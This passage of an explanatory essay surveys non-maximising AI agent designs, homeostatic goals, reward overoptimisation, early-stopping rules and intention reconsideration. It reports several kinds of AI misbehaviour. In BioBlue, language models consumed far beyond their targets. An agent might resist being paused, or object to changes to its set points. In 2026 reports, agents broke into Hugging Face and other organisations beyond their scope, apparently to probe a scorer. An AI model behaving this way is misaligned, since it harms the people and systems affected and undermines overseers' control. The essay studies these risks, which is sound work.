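This criterion works against the tendency to keep options open that Turner and Tadepalli described. In their Pac-Man example, an agent that prefers a low disordering potential leans towards the ghost. Heitzig replied to Turner that the counting argument seems to assume an agent that picks at random from the acceptable plans, whereas his agents choose by safety criteria. The reply is convincing if the criterion is strong enough to outweigh the number of options on the other side, which depends on the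 task.

Judging safety one step at a time can fail even in very simple tasks. Heitzig's team considered an agent that has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. The moderate plan is to harvest two every day. The team tried two criteria meant to discourage extreme actions. Under the first, the agent prefers actions that keep the target near the middle of the totals it will still be able to reach. Under the second, it prefers actions that change the stock as little as possible that day.

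| Criterion | Apples harvested on days 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Keep the target near the middle of the range | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Change the stock as little as possible today | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |

The first agent rushes and the second procrastinates, and both harvest the maximum on two days. Adding the two criteria doesn't help much, because an agent using the sum still takes six apples on the first day and then four, two and one. Neither criterion accounts for what today's choice will require later.

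Farsighted criteria account for this because they add up the expected effects over the rest of the task. The agent can compute them backwards from the end, as it does the expected totals, though for some it must first work out how it will behave at every later step. Dima and colleagues give formulas for several of these criteria, but their experiments measure how hard it is to find reference plans and don't test whether the criteria prevent harm.

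### Whether optimisation comes back

An agent that always takes the action with the best safety score is an optimiser again, like the one that looked for the least effort and harm. Heitzig's team acknowledges this and warns that even a combination of many criteria may turn out to be one more badly specified objective. It therefore recommends a random choice that merely favours safer actions. If $g_j(a)$ is the score of action $a$ on criterion $j$, with higher scores for greater danger, and $\alpha_j$ is the weight of that criterion, the agent chooses $a$ with probability proportional to

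$$e^{-\beta \sum_j \alpha_j g_j(a)}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly safety counts. When $\beta$ is zero, the agent's choice is completely random, and as $\beta$ grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing the least dangerous action. The team suggests setting $\beta$ so that the safest action is a fixed number of times as likely as the most dangerous one.

Suppose that number is 100, and that there are 1,000 dangerous actions and one safe one. The agent then takes the safe action only 9% of the time. If the number is a million, the agent takes the safe action 99.9% of the time, but it is then in practice minimising the danger score, with all the risks that brings. An intermediate number works well only if dangerous actions are already fairly rare. Heitzig similarly objects to choosing at random among acceptable plans, because the unsafe ones may not be rare enough.

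Some critics doubt that an agent can avoid maximising, because mathematicians can describe any consistent behaviour as maximising some function. Heitzig accepts that such a function always exists, since one can invent a function that gives a score of 1 to whatever a program does and 0 to everything else. But he argues that a function invented afterwards plays no part in how the program chooses, and the danger he wants to remove is a process that searches for the extreme value of some measure of the world. This seems right, though his own design contains a version of that process, because the agent has to work out how it would maximise and minimise each quantity to find the limits of what is possible. Only the decision rule keeps it from carrying out those plans in full.

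The design addresses the problem of Bostrom's paperclip maker, which keeps recounting its paperclips to become more certain that it has met its goal. Heitzig says that an acceptable goal must include a probability of success well below 100%, so that the agent does not pursue certainty. But if the easiest method succeeds 99% of the time and the range ends at 95%, the agent must sometimes fail on purpose. When Dima and colleagues treat the probability of a desirable event as one of their quantities, they let the range extend to 100%. The agent then doesn't need to fail on purpose, but nothing in the range stops it from recounting.

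The approach also depends on an accurate world model. If the bus reaches the market half the time instead of two-thirds of the time, the butler brings home 1.875 apples on average while its calculations still show 2.5. This kind of error is easy to notice over several weeks, but it would be much harder to correct in a task that happens only once. If the model leaves out a side effect, the safety criteria cannot measure it.

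Someone must also choose the quantities and the ranges. A range of 38 to 42 kilograms still permits 40 kilograms of flour, and ruling that out requires a second quantity, such as the number of different foods. If the range is too narrow, only drastic plans may meet it. One critic argued that the real problem is conflicting goals, since an AI that wants "just a few trillion" paperclips might still decide to disable anyone who could stop it. Heitzig replied that avoiding maximisation may be necessary for safety but is not a complete plan for it. He thinks a system should refuse tasks that conflict with other people's goals, and that for the most powerful systems something like a human jury may have to approve each plan. The project also does not yet address agents that meet their own range by causing another system to maximise.

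### The earlier learning method and the later work

The project began with learning by trial and error rather than with planning. *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an internship under Heitzig in which Clément Dumas, then a final-year bachelor's student, tried to train agents to meet an aspiration this way. He adapted Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent gradually improves its estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring.

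In the first version, the agent aimed at each step for a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the way between the values of the worst and best available actions. This fraction predicted the final result poorly. In one small example the expected total was $20\lambda^2$, so an agent set halfway could expect 5 when the maximum was 20. Dumas then tried rescaling the target from one step to the next. This showed promise on slot-machine problems but was unstable in more complex settings, where the cruder method of subtracting past rewards from the target often worked better.

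An ordinary Q-learner only has to rank the actions correctly. If it estimates the values of two actions as 3 and 5 when they are 6 and 10, it still picks the better one. An agent that aims for 5 makes the same choice and gets 10, twice its target. Rescaling needs three sets of accurate estimates, and each changes as the others improve. Early in training, the agents underestimated the rewards of their actions, so they took the most rewarding ones and overshot. Some later learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of each attempt. A revised version, which learned its upper and lower limits separately, matched the subtraction method in two of the test environments after a million training steps but did poorly in a third.

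Heitzig concluded that most of these difficulties came from the learning algorithms and had little to do with aspirations, so he switched to planning with a known model. The project also adopted the working hypothesis that designers must write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from whatever the system learns, which would rule out a single large neural network that both predicts and decides. Dima and colleagues have not entirely given up on learning, and report preliminary experiments in which learning one quantity seemed workable.

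The project was still small in January 2026, when its page listed about 15 part-time volunteers and included a request for funding. At that time, the online series *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* had five posts and did not include a promised one on farsighted safety criteria.

Heitzig has meanwhile turned to the related idea that an AI should look after people's power to achieve their own goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes agents that softly maximise a measure of this power, and tests them in a small grid world. Such agents should hesitate before irreversible changes and ask for confirmation. But they might also manipulate people's beliefs, or sometimes refuse to be paused, if doing so increased humans' total power. The proposal sets no range for human power, so it lacks the upper limit that distinguished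 the earlier designs and relies on the measure being good enough to be softly maximised.

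## Overshoot and how a system could detect it

The two kinds of overshoot need different remedies. A system can overshoot the amount wanted, as when the pantry holds 70 kilograms of food instead of 40, and an upper limit on the goal deals with this. It can also overshoot the proxy, as when the shelves get heavier while more and more food ends up in the bin. This is harder to prevent because the score rises in much the same way before and after the point where raising it stops helping.

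### Set points and homeostatic goals

Animals keep their temperature, blood sugar and water near certain levels, and too much of any of these is as dangerous as too little. Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that AI agents should have homeostatic goals of this kind. A simple version gives each goal $i$ a set point $s_i$ and a weight $w_i$, and the agent tries to minimise

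$$L = \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - s_i)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the current amount. For the pantry, suppose the set point is 40 kilograms and the weight is 1. The alternative is a linear reward of one point per kilogram.

| Food on the shelves | Linear reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 kg | 30 | 100 |
| 39 kg | 39 | 1 |
| 40 kg | 40 | 0 |
| 41 kg | 41 | 1 |
| 70 kg | 70 | 900 |

The linear reward rises by one with every kilogram, so more food always scores higher. Under the penalty, the 31st kilogram adds 19 points, the 40th adds one, and the 41st subtracts one. A system with 70 kilograms in stock therefore has good reason to stop ordering and even to give food away. The penalty also discourages gambles that a target range for the expected total would allow. An even chance of 0 or 80 kilograms averages 40, but its average penalty is 1,600.

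When a system has several set points, each one limits how far it pursues the others. As Pihlakas points out, eating twice the normal amount does not make up for having nothing to drink. Suppose the family also wants 40 litres of water, has 30 of each, and the system can carry home 10 kilograms in all. With a linear reward for each, 10 kilograms of food and no water scores as well as five of each, and if food counts for even slightly more, the system buys only food. With squared penalties, buying only food leaves a total penalty of $0^2 + 10^2 = 100$, while buying five of each leaves $5^2 + 5^2 = 50$. The system therefore gains most by working on whatever is furthest from its set point.

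Some goals, such as saving money, have no natural upper limit. For these Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns, so that each extra pound is worth less than the last. If doubling the family's savings always has the same value, going from £1,000 to £2,000 is worth only as much as going from £100 to £200, and a neglected goal soon becomes more attractive than more saving. But an extra pound never becomes harmful, so an agent with only this goal would go on saving for ever. The method therefore depends on other goals that compete for the same resources.

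An agent that minimises a penalty is still an optimiser. For a single goal with a weight of 1, its expected penalty is

$$E[(x - s)^2] = (E[x] - s)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(x).$$

Once the average is right, the agent can still gain by reducing the variance, so a weaker form of Bostrom's endless recounting remains. Reducing the typical error from 1 kilogram to 0.1 lowers the penalty by 0.99, but reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers it by only 0.0099. Giving the agent even a small penalty for spending time or money would stop this. Pihlakas warns that an agent with a very strong safety constraint might similarly use the universe's resources to verify that it was safe, so he would apply diminishing returns to safety checks too.

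Pihlakas also expects homeostatic agents to be easier to correct, because an agent that has met its goals can rest and has no strong reason to stop people from giving it new ones. But if the family plans to raise the set point to 60 kilograms, an agent that judges the future by its present set point expects a penalty of 400 and has a reason to object. Pihlakas proposes that the agent should assume from the start that its set points may change. Designers would have to build in this assumption, because it does not follow from the penalty.

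He lists other unsolved problems. An agent that balances its goals too finely may waste its time running between food and water. If one set point is impossible to reach, that goal always remains the furthest from being met and can take up all the agent's effort, so the agent needs some way to give up on it.

### Tests of whether language models can hold a quantity steady

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple simulations. Each model ran each simulation ten times, for 100 steps per run. At every step, the model received the current amounts, its latest rewards and the full history, and replied with one or two whole numbers. The simulation reported a separate reward for each goal, with no total, so the rewards showed when the model was neglecting a goal.

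In one simulation, the model had to keep a level near a target by choosing how much to consume. The level also changed at random by between −5 and +3 units at each step, so it fell by one unit on average if the model consumed nothing. Each unit consumed earned one point, but if the level was more than ten units from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the difference. Both models tested largely succeeded, and their rare failures did not involve runaway consumption.

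Another simulation had two such levels. They were independent, so the task was the same as before, done twice, but both models sometimes drove one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for 41 steps, then added to the second at nearly every step and finished 227 units above the target of 100. In another, it increased its consumption by five units at a time and ended with one level almost 11,000 units above its target. Near the end of that run, it was earning about 300 points a step for consumption and losing about 100,000 for excess. In the steps from this run that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print, the other level stayed within ten units of its target.

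A third simulation tested diminishing returns. At each step, the model split up to ten units between two goals, neither of which had an upper limit, and it lost points if their totals drifted apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first goal from step 11 on, and the totals ended at 1,076 and 154. At those totals, ten more units would have earned about 0.9 points for the first goal or about 6.3 for the second. Adding a sentence about the benefit of balance to the instructions improved performance, but some runs still failed in this way.

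In the fourth simulation, the model harvested from a stock of food that regrew faster when the model left more of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much. GPT-4o mini instead let the stock reach its maximum and then harvested too little, often cycling needlessly between harvests of two, three and four units.

These results show that runaway consumption can happen but not how often it does. Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified failures by reading the logs and reported no overall failure rates, and in some runs the models succeeded throughout. Both models are also much less capable than those of 2026. Their instructions were to "optimise for the best rewards", and consumption always earned some reward, which may have encouraged them to consume more. However, the simulation with a single level used the same instruction and also rewarded all consumption, and the models had little trouble with it.

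Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes. The models may fall back on maximising when they are unsure, or their training may have rewarded them for a simple sum of goals. They may also copy their own recent actions, so a model that consumes 15, 20, 25, 30 and then 35 units could be continuing a number pattern. Whatever the cause, the models were given the excess as a number and kept consuming too much. A few lines of ordinary code that blocked any consumption above the set point would have prevented all the runaway cases in the simulations with set points.

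### When the proxy rises and the true value falls

Such a rule needs a measurable quantity and a known amount that is enough. Neither is available when the proxy itself is wrong. Cross and colleagues describe how optimisation shifts probability between outcomes, using a number $k$ for the agent's optimising power. One version multiplies the starting probability of each outcome $x$ by $e^{k\,g(x)}$, where $g(x)$ is the agent's rating of $x$, and rescales the results to add up to one. This works like training with a KL penalty.

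In the railway junction example, the agent rates the three safe settings as people do (0.9, 0.7 and 0.4), but it rates the crash at 1 instead of 0. Suppose the crash starts with a probability of 1% and each safe setting with 33%.

| Optimising power $k$ | Chance of a crash | Agent's average rating | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 6% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
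| 50 | 82% | 0.98 | 0.16 |

At first, optimisation helps because it mostly replaces settings that delay a train with the one that lets both trains go straight, and the crash is too rare to matter much. People's rating peaks when $k$ is about 9. Beyond that, the agent keeps improving its own rating, but mainly by making the crash more likely, and people's rating falls towards zero.

People who are content with many outcomes are safer from such errors. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate $m$ states as perfect and use at least three different ratings overall, a proxy must be wrong about at least $m + 1$ states before maximising it is certain to lead to the worst state. At a junction where people considered two of the four settings perfect, it would take three errors instead of one to guarantee the worst setting. This argument for satisficing concerns people's values instead of the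 agent's decision rule, and it helps only if people are content with many outcomes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured rise-and-fall curves in language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled pairs of replies, and the researchers used the labels to train proxy reward models with between three million and three billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its gold score. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the score followed

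$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for illustration, the gold score rises to 1 at $d = 2$, returns to 0 at $d = 4$ and is negative after that. The peak comes at about 148 samples per reply and the return to zero at about 24 million, so the decline can be much slower than the rise.

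Gao and colleagues arrived at this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict the results with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they replaced the $\beta d$ inside the brackets with $\beta \log d$. Training the proxy on more data raised gold scores and reduced their decline. A KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although they warned that this might depend on their training settings.

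These experiments used models from the GPT-3 period, and the gold standard was itself a model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge of quality, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, though a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The decline can therefore occur without a separate reward model to exploit.

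### A rule for stopping early

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the decline geometrically and derive a rule for stopping before it begins. They describe an agent's behaviour by a list, $\eta$, of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later occasions counting for less. The agent's expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action. The proxy and the true reward are then two directions in the same space, and the angle between them measures how wrong the proxy is. If the angle is zero, they rank all behaviours identically.

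Training first moves the agent straight in the direction of the proxy. This also increases the true reward if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. But an agent cannot take an action a negative number of times, and its time is limited, so the possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces. When the agent reaches a face, it has to move along it. The new direction still increases the proxy, but it may reduce the true reward.

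Suppose the designers are sure that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$, and let $\varphi$ be the angle between the proxy and the direction in which the agent is now moving. If $\varphi + \theta$ is more than 90 degrees, at least one true reward that the designers have not ruled out would fall. The proxy rises by $\lVert R_1 \rVert \cos\varphi$ per unit of movement, where $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, leaving out any part that cannot affect the ranking of behaviours. Since $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$ exactly when the two angles add up to more than 90 degrees, the agent should stop as soon as

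$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved in } \eta} \;<\; \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert.$$

The agent stops when the proxy's rate of increase falls below a percentage of its greatest possible rate that depends on $\theta$. This threshold is about 17% if $\theta$ is 10 degrees, 50% if it is 30 degrees and 87% if it is 60 degrees.

The rule needs no information about the true reward except $\theta$. If $\theta$ is large enough, the true reward never falls during training. If the proxy's gains per unit of movement also diminish steadily, no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case. Setting $\theta$ too high only makes the agent stop sooner than it needs to, but setting it too low can, at worst, lead to as much harm as having no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from the way the proxy was learned and the amount of data behind it, or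 by comparing the proxy with a more expensive standard such as expert judgement.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on many small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and random networks. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented this every time but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the world. It loses reward because it makes the agent stop as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if nearly all the others would keep rising. Stopping early had no benefit in the roughly 80% of experiments where the true reward would not have fallen. They recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a decline is essential.

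The rule also requires the frequencies in $\eta$. Even in a simulation, estimating them from trial runs can take a lot of computation and give noisy results, and nobody could list every situation that a general AI might meet. The rule may be more useful as a rough warning sign. When a system has to change its behaviour a great deal to raise the proxy slightly, its designers have reason to distrust the gains.

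### How much optimisation a proxy can support

The quality of a learned proxy depends on how much feedback went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use this to calculate how far it is worth going. In their theoretical model, each possible reply has a true value drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. People have compared $M$ pairs of replies, and each reply has a probability $p$ of being relevant to a new prompt. The researchers prove that a system with a KL budget of $K$ can improve on the original model by at most

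$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

A system with a small budget cannot move far enough to use everything it has learned. As the budget grows, the data eventually limit the gain instead, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies and only a fraction $p$ of these are relevant. If $p$ is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons can support a budget of about 5.3 nats and a gain of at most $3.3\sigma$. A million comparisons can support 9.9 nats and at most $4.4\sigma$, so a hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by only about a third.

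To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained much smaller proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the difference between the two logarithmic formulas was statistically significant only for the larger proxies. With either one, extra data bring less and less improvement.

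The theorem limits how much a system can gain but does not predict a decline. In the theoretical model, a system that made the best use of its data would level off once it had learned all it could from them, whereas following a real proxy can make a system do worse. The experiments also did not test real human preferences, which were left for later work.

Kwa and colleagues' result for light-tailed errors assumed that the errors were independent of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the error are light-tailed. They also give an example with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error in which over-optimisation occurs. Designers therefore need to know how common extreme errors are, but ordinary testing reveals little about this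 because extreme errors rarely appear in a small sample.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation is too much. Even with a perfect objective, a trained system would depart from it, because its network cannot represent every behaviour, its data are only a sample, and training ends before it finds the best solution. In practice, the objective also differs from what the developers intended. The paper argues that without a mathematical description of these gaps, developers cannot tell harmless ones from those that become dangerous under strong optimisation.

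Karwowski and colleagues calculate a safe stopping point by assuming a reliable bound on the angle, and Aouad and colleagues calculate a sensible budget by assuming that values are independent and follow a bell curve. *Take Goodhart Seriously* says this kind of description is missing. If designers have good evidence for such assumptions, they can calculate a limit. Otherwise they have to choose one by judgement, and setting it too low may sacrifice a lot of value. Marklund and colleagues find that constraining an AI's capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and leads to valuable outcomes, but designers still have to find that amount.

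### Signals available to a deployed system

Researchers can see the true value fall in an experiment because they have a gold standard. A deployed system usually has only its proxy, and related measures may look equally good. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes mode collapse, a failure in which a language model learns to give a narrow range of replies. Its reward improves, its KL divergence stabilises, and each reply scores well by itself. The problem becomes visible only when someone compares many replies for variety or tests whether performance drops when prompts are reworded. Standard training seldom includes such measurements.

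One remedy is to keep a second measure, as when the family checks the bin as well as the shelves. This works best if the measure stays out of the system's objective, because a system rewarded for an empty bin has a reason to get rid of spoiled food somewhere else.

Distance from familiar behaviour is another possible signal, but KL divergence is an unreliable measure of it. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement. A limit that suits one method may therefore be far too loose for another.

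People can also check a sample of the system's actions, which works well for common failures. At the railway junction with $k = 20$, where 18% of outcomes are crashes, ten random checks in a simulator have an 86% chance of finding at least one crash. But if a disaster happens once in 10,000 actions, 300 checks will miss it 97% of the time. For rare disasters, a system needs limits that it can check before acting.

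An obvious limit of this kind is the scope of the task, meaning which systems the agent may use and what it may do to them. Reports from 2026 suggest that some agents do not respect it reliably. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked. If so, they had overshot the proxy, since their interest had moved from the task to the scoring. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

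According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These reports do not establish how often agents exceed their tasks, and tests of hacking ability are unusual because they ask agents to break into things. But the reports suggest that scope is easier to monitor than value. OpenAI could test whether its planned model stayed within bounds without settling what people ultimately want, and it found the problem before release. However, a scope limit is useful only if its designers set it correctly, and an agent can stay within it and still fill the pantry with food that nobody will eat.

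Detecting an overshoot also does not guarantee that the system will stop. The language models in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's simulations kept consuming even when their inputs showed that they were far above their targets. It would be safer to have a separate mechanism that halts the system when it reaches a limit, so that stopping does not depend on the process pursuing the proxy.

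## Reconsidering a goal while pursuing it

A hard limit can stop a system that has gone too far, but a task can also become pointless while the system is well within its limits. Suppose a school gives a system £300 to buy food and drink for a summer party on Saturday. By Wednesday it has spent £120, at sensible prices and in the right quantities, when the organisers cancel the party. Any further purchase would be a waste, even though the system is still within its budget.

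### Four things a system can reconsider

While it is shopping, the system could reconsider its plan, an instrumental goal, the purpose behind its instructions, or its final goal.

| What it reconsiders | The question | An example from the party |
|---|---|---|
| Its plan | Is this still a good way to reach the goal? | The usual shop has run out of paper cups, so the system orders them elsewhere |
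| An instrumental goal | Does the larger goal still require this step? | Another school offers to lend 100 glasses, so nobody needs paper cups |
| The purpose behind the instruction | Do the organisers still have their reason for asking? | The party is off, so the system stops buying and returns what it can |
| Its final goal | Is the thing it pursues for its own sake worth pursuing? | The system considers whether it should care about completing shopping lists at all |

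The organisers' purpose is distinct from the system's final goal. If the system's final goal is to help the organisers, learning of the cancellation changes its beliefs but not that goal, and it stops shopping. If its final goal is to complete shopping lists, the news gives it no reason to stop. So if designers choose the final goal well, a system can do much of what people want from reassessment without revising that goal.

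The cancellation is easy to miss because no step of the plan fails. The shops are open, the cups are in stock and the payments go through. A system that reconsiders only when a step fails would complete the plan.

### Bratman's theory of intentions

A system that kept asking all four questions would have little time left for shopping. People have the same difficulty, which is central to the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention. As he argues in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), people form intentions about the future mainly because deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance, and because they need to coordinate with each other and with their own later activities.

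Bratman's example is his intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. It gives him the definite problem of how to get to the airport, and his other plans help narrow the answers. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting a friend then, so he only has to choose between a taxi and a bus. If he kept reconsidering whether to fly on Sunday, he would lose these benefits, and his wife couldn't plan to meet him.

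An intention therefore has to be somewhat resistant to reconsideration, even when new information arrives. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, which a person has no general reason to act on if their view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this comparison can lead people to overlook the value of keeping intentions stable.

Some new beliefs require a person to reconsider a goal. For example, someone who comes to believe that a goal is impossible can no longer rationally intend to achieve it. Other beliefs, such as an extra reason in favour of the plan, normally do not require reconsideration. The difficult cases lie in between. Someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert may find on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected, or may hear about a string quartet on the way. They can still go to the theatre, but they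 now have some reason to reconsider.

Bratman divides these cases by what would happen if the person did think again. They might keep their intention, in which case reconsidering would waste time. They might change it, but gain too little to justify the time and effort. Reconsidering is worthwhile only in the third case, where they change it and gain enough to justify the time and effort. It can take a lot of effort because plans depend on each other, and a person who gives up the theatre may also have to move dinner and let a friend know.

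People can't carefully work out which case they are in whenever something changes, so they rely mostly on habits. Bratman judges these habits by their long-term results. If a habit serves someone well overall, it can be reasonable for them to carry on with a plan they would have dropped if they had stopped to think. Similarly, a shopping system might read every message from the party's organisers and ignore advertisements from rival shops. It would then detect the party's cancellation, though it would sometimes miss a bargain.

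Bratman limits this defence of habit when applying it to people, because he doesn't want anyone to follow a useful rule for its own sake. He conjectures that the limits may be unnecessary for designers specifying a machine's general architecture.

### From intentions to software agents

Bratman's theory led to a family of programs called belief-desire-intention agents. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs as the system's information, desires as its motivation and intentions as the results of its deliberation. The party system might believe that a shop sells cups, desire a cheap and pleasant party, and intend to buy 100 cups by Thursday. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) distinguish deciding what to achieve (deliberation) from deciding how to achieve it (means-ends reasoning).

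In 2001, Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, set out the usual program as a loop:

1. The agent observes its surroundings and updates its beliefs.
2. It decides whether to reconsider its intentions.
3. If it does reconsider, it works out its options, chooses among them, and makes a new plan if the old one no longer suits its intentions.
4. It carries out the next action in its plan and returns to the start.

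Step 2 has to take much less computation than step 3, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) proposed an early solution in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. Their agent has a filter that discards any option incompatible with its existing plans. A second mechanism, the filter override, lets a discarded option through if it meets certain conditions, and the agent then weighs it against its current intention.

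They illustrate the design with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off with a new picture tube to fix a dead screen. If she finds that the contrast is merely turned down, reconsidering is worthwhile, because adjusting it is far cheaper than fitting a tube. If she finds that she could repair the old tube, comparing the options is complicated and repair is only slightly better, so she would have done better to replace the tube without deliberating and get on with her next job. Sometimes she reconsiders but keeps her original plan, in which case the deliberation was wasted.

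No designer can build an override that reopens a plan only when reconsidering it is worthwhile, because that would require knowing the result of the deliberation in advance. If the result were known, the agent could adopt the new option without deliberating. Making Rosie less likely to reconsider needlessly also makes her more likely to miss a worthwhile change. If picture tubes are expensive, it may make sense for her to consider every alternative to using one, even though some of this thinking will be wasted. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, becoming harder to interrupt when too many of its deliberations are fruitless.

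A later robot called Milou shows the difference between changing a plan and changing an instrumental goal. In *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues had Milou collect potato crisps from two rooms of a simulated factory and take them to a laboratory. One program planned Milou's route, and another decided where to go next. The route planner continually reported two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how far Milou had achieved the current intention and one for how adequate the route was.

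About 20 seconds into the run, Milou found the door to room A closed, and the adequacy of the route fell to 0. The planner found another route, through a cluttered corridor, but its adequacy was only 0.2. At about 30 seconds, the other program sent Milou to room B first instead. So Milou changed its plan, then its immediate goal. But neither number would have changed if the laboratory had no longer needed any crisps, because both measured progress towards a room.

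The same is true of Rosie, who never considers whether anyone still uses the terminal. These agents can revise their plans and instrumental goals, but they don't review the purpose of the job. A programmer could make them do so, for example by giving Milou a belief about whether the laboratory wants crisps and a rule for what to do if it doesn't. That works only for changes the programmer thought of.

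### Experiments on how often to reconsider

Most experiments on reconsideration have used the Tileworld, a simulated grid that Pollack and Ringuette (1990) presented in *Introducing the Tileworld*. Holes appear and disappear at random, and an agent earns points by pushing tiles into them. While the agent is heading for one hole, that hole may vanish or a better one may open nearby. Later researchers often removed the tiles, so the agent only had to reach a hole.

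*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared agents that reconsidered at different intervals. A cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, a bold one only after finishing its current plan, and others after a fixed number of ticks. According to *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (Cariani), the bold agents did best when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time deliberating, and the cautious ones did best when it changed very fast. Cariani prefers to call the bold agents stubborn.

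Schut and Wooldridge added an adaptive agent, which decided for itself when to reconsider. All holes were worth the same, and the agent could move one square at a time in any direction on a grid 20 squares wide. Each run lasted 15,000 time steps, and the researchers repeated each experiment 25 times. They set the time needed to form a plan at 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps, and varied the speed of the world relative to the agent from 1 to 80. Holes lasted between 240 and 960 ticks. At a speed of 1, a hole would last longer than the agent needed to cross the grid, but at 80 it would last for only about 3 to 12 of the agent's moves.

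The adaptive agent used a simple rule. It reconsidered unless

$$\text{distance to its target} \;<\; \frac{\text{average distance to a square on the grid}}{\text{estimated number of new holes}}.$$

The right-hand side is a rough guess at how close the nearest new hole might be. If the average distance is 8 and about two holes have appeared since the agent last deliberated, the guess is 4. An agent three steps from its target carries on, and one six steps away reconsiders.

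Schut and Wooldridge scored each agent by the points it earned as a share of the points available. When planning took no steps, the bold agent beat the cautious one until the world's speed reached about 28, and the cautious agent did better at higher speeds. The adaptive agent beat both at every speed. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's score fell most, because it made a new plan after every move, and the adaptive agent scored about the same as the bold one.

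Schut and Wooldridge still preferred the adaptive agent in this case because it made far fewer moves for a similar score. This advantage is harder to interpret because an agent that stands still to plan also makes fewer moves, and the adaptive agent reconsidered more often as planning took longer. They explain this increase by saying that more can change during a long planning period. However, the Tileworld rule has no term for planning time, so nothing in it would make the agent reconsider less often when planning was slow.

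The experiments give good evidence that the best frequency depends on how fast the world changes and how long a review takes. They also suggest that an agent does better if it can adjust this frequency, though the researchers gave the agent they tested accurate and unchanging statistics about how often holes appear. Cariani doubts that the agent's rule measures the value of deliberation at all, since it ignores how close the new holes are. He also thinks that "metareasoning", or reasoning about one's own reasoning, is too grand a name for comparing two features of the environment. Van Zee and Icard have since developed several other metareasoning strategies for the Tileworld.

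In all these experiments, an agent reconsiders which hole to go to, but never whether filling holes is worthwhile. The experiments test policies for reviewing instrumental goals, and researchers can rank those policies by a fixed score. It is less clear what would count as the best policy for reviewing the score itself.

### When a review is worth its cost

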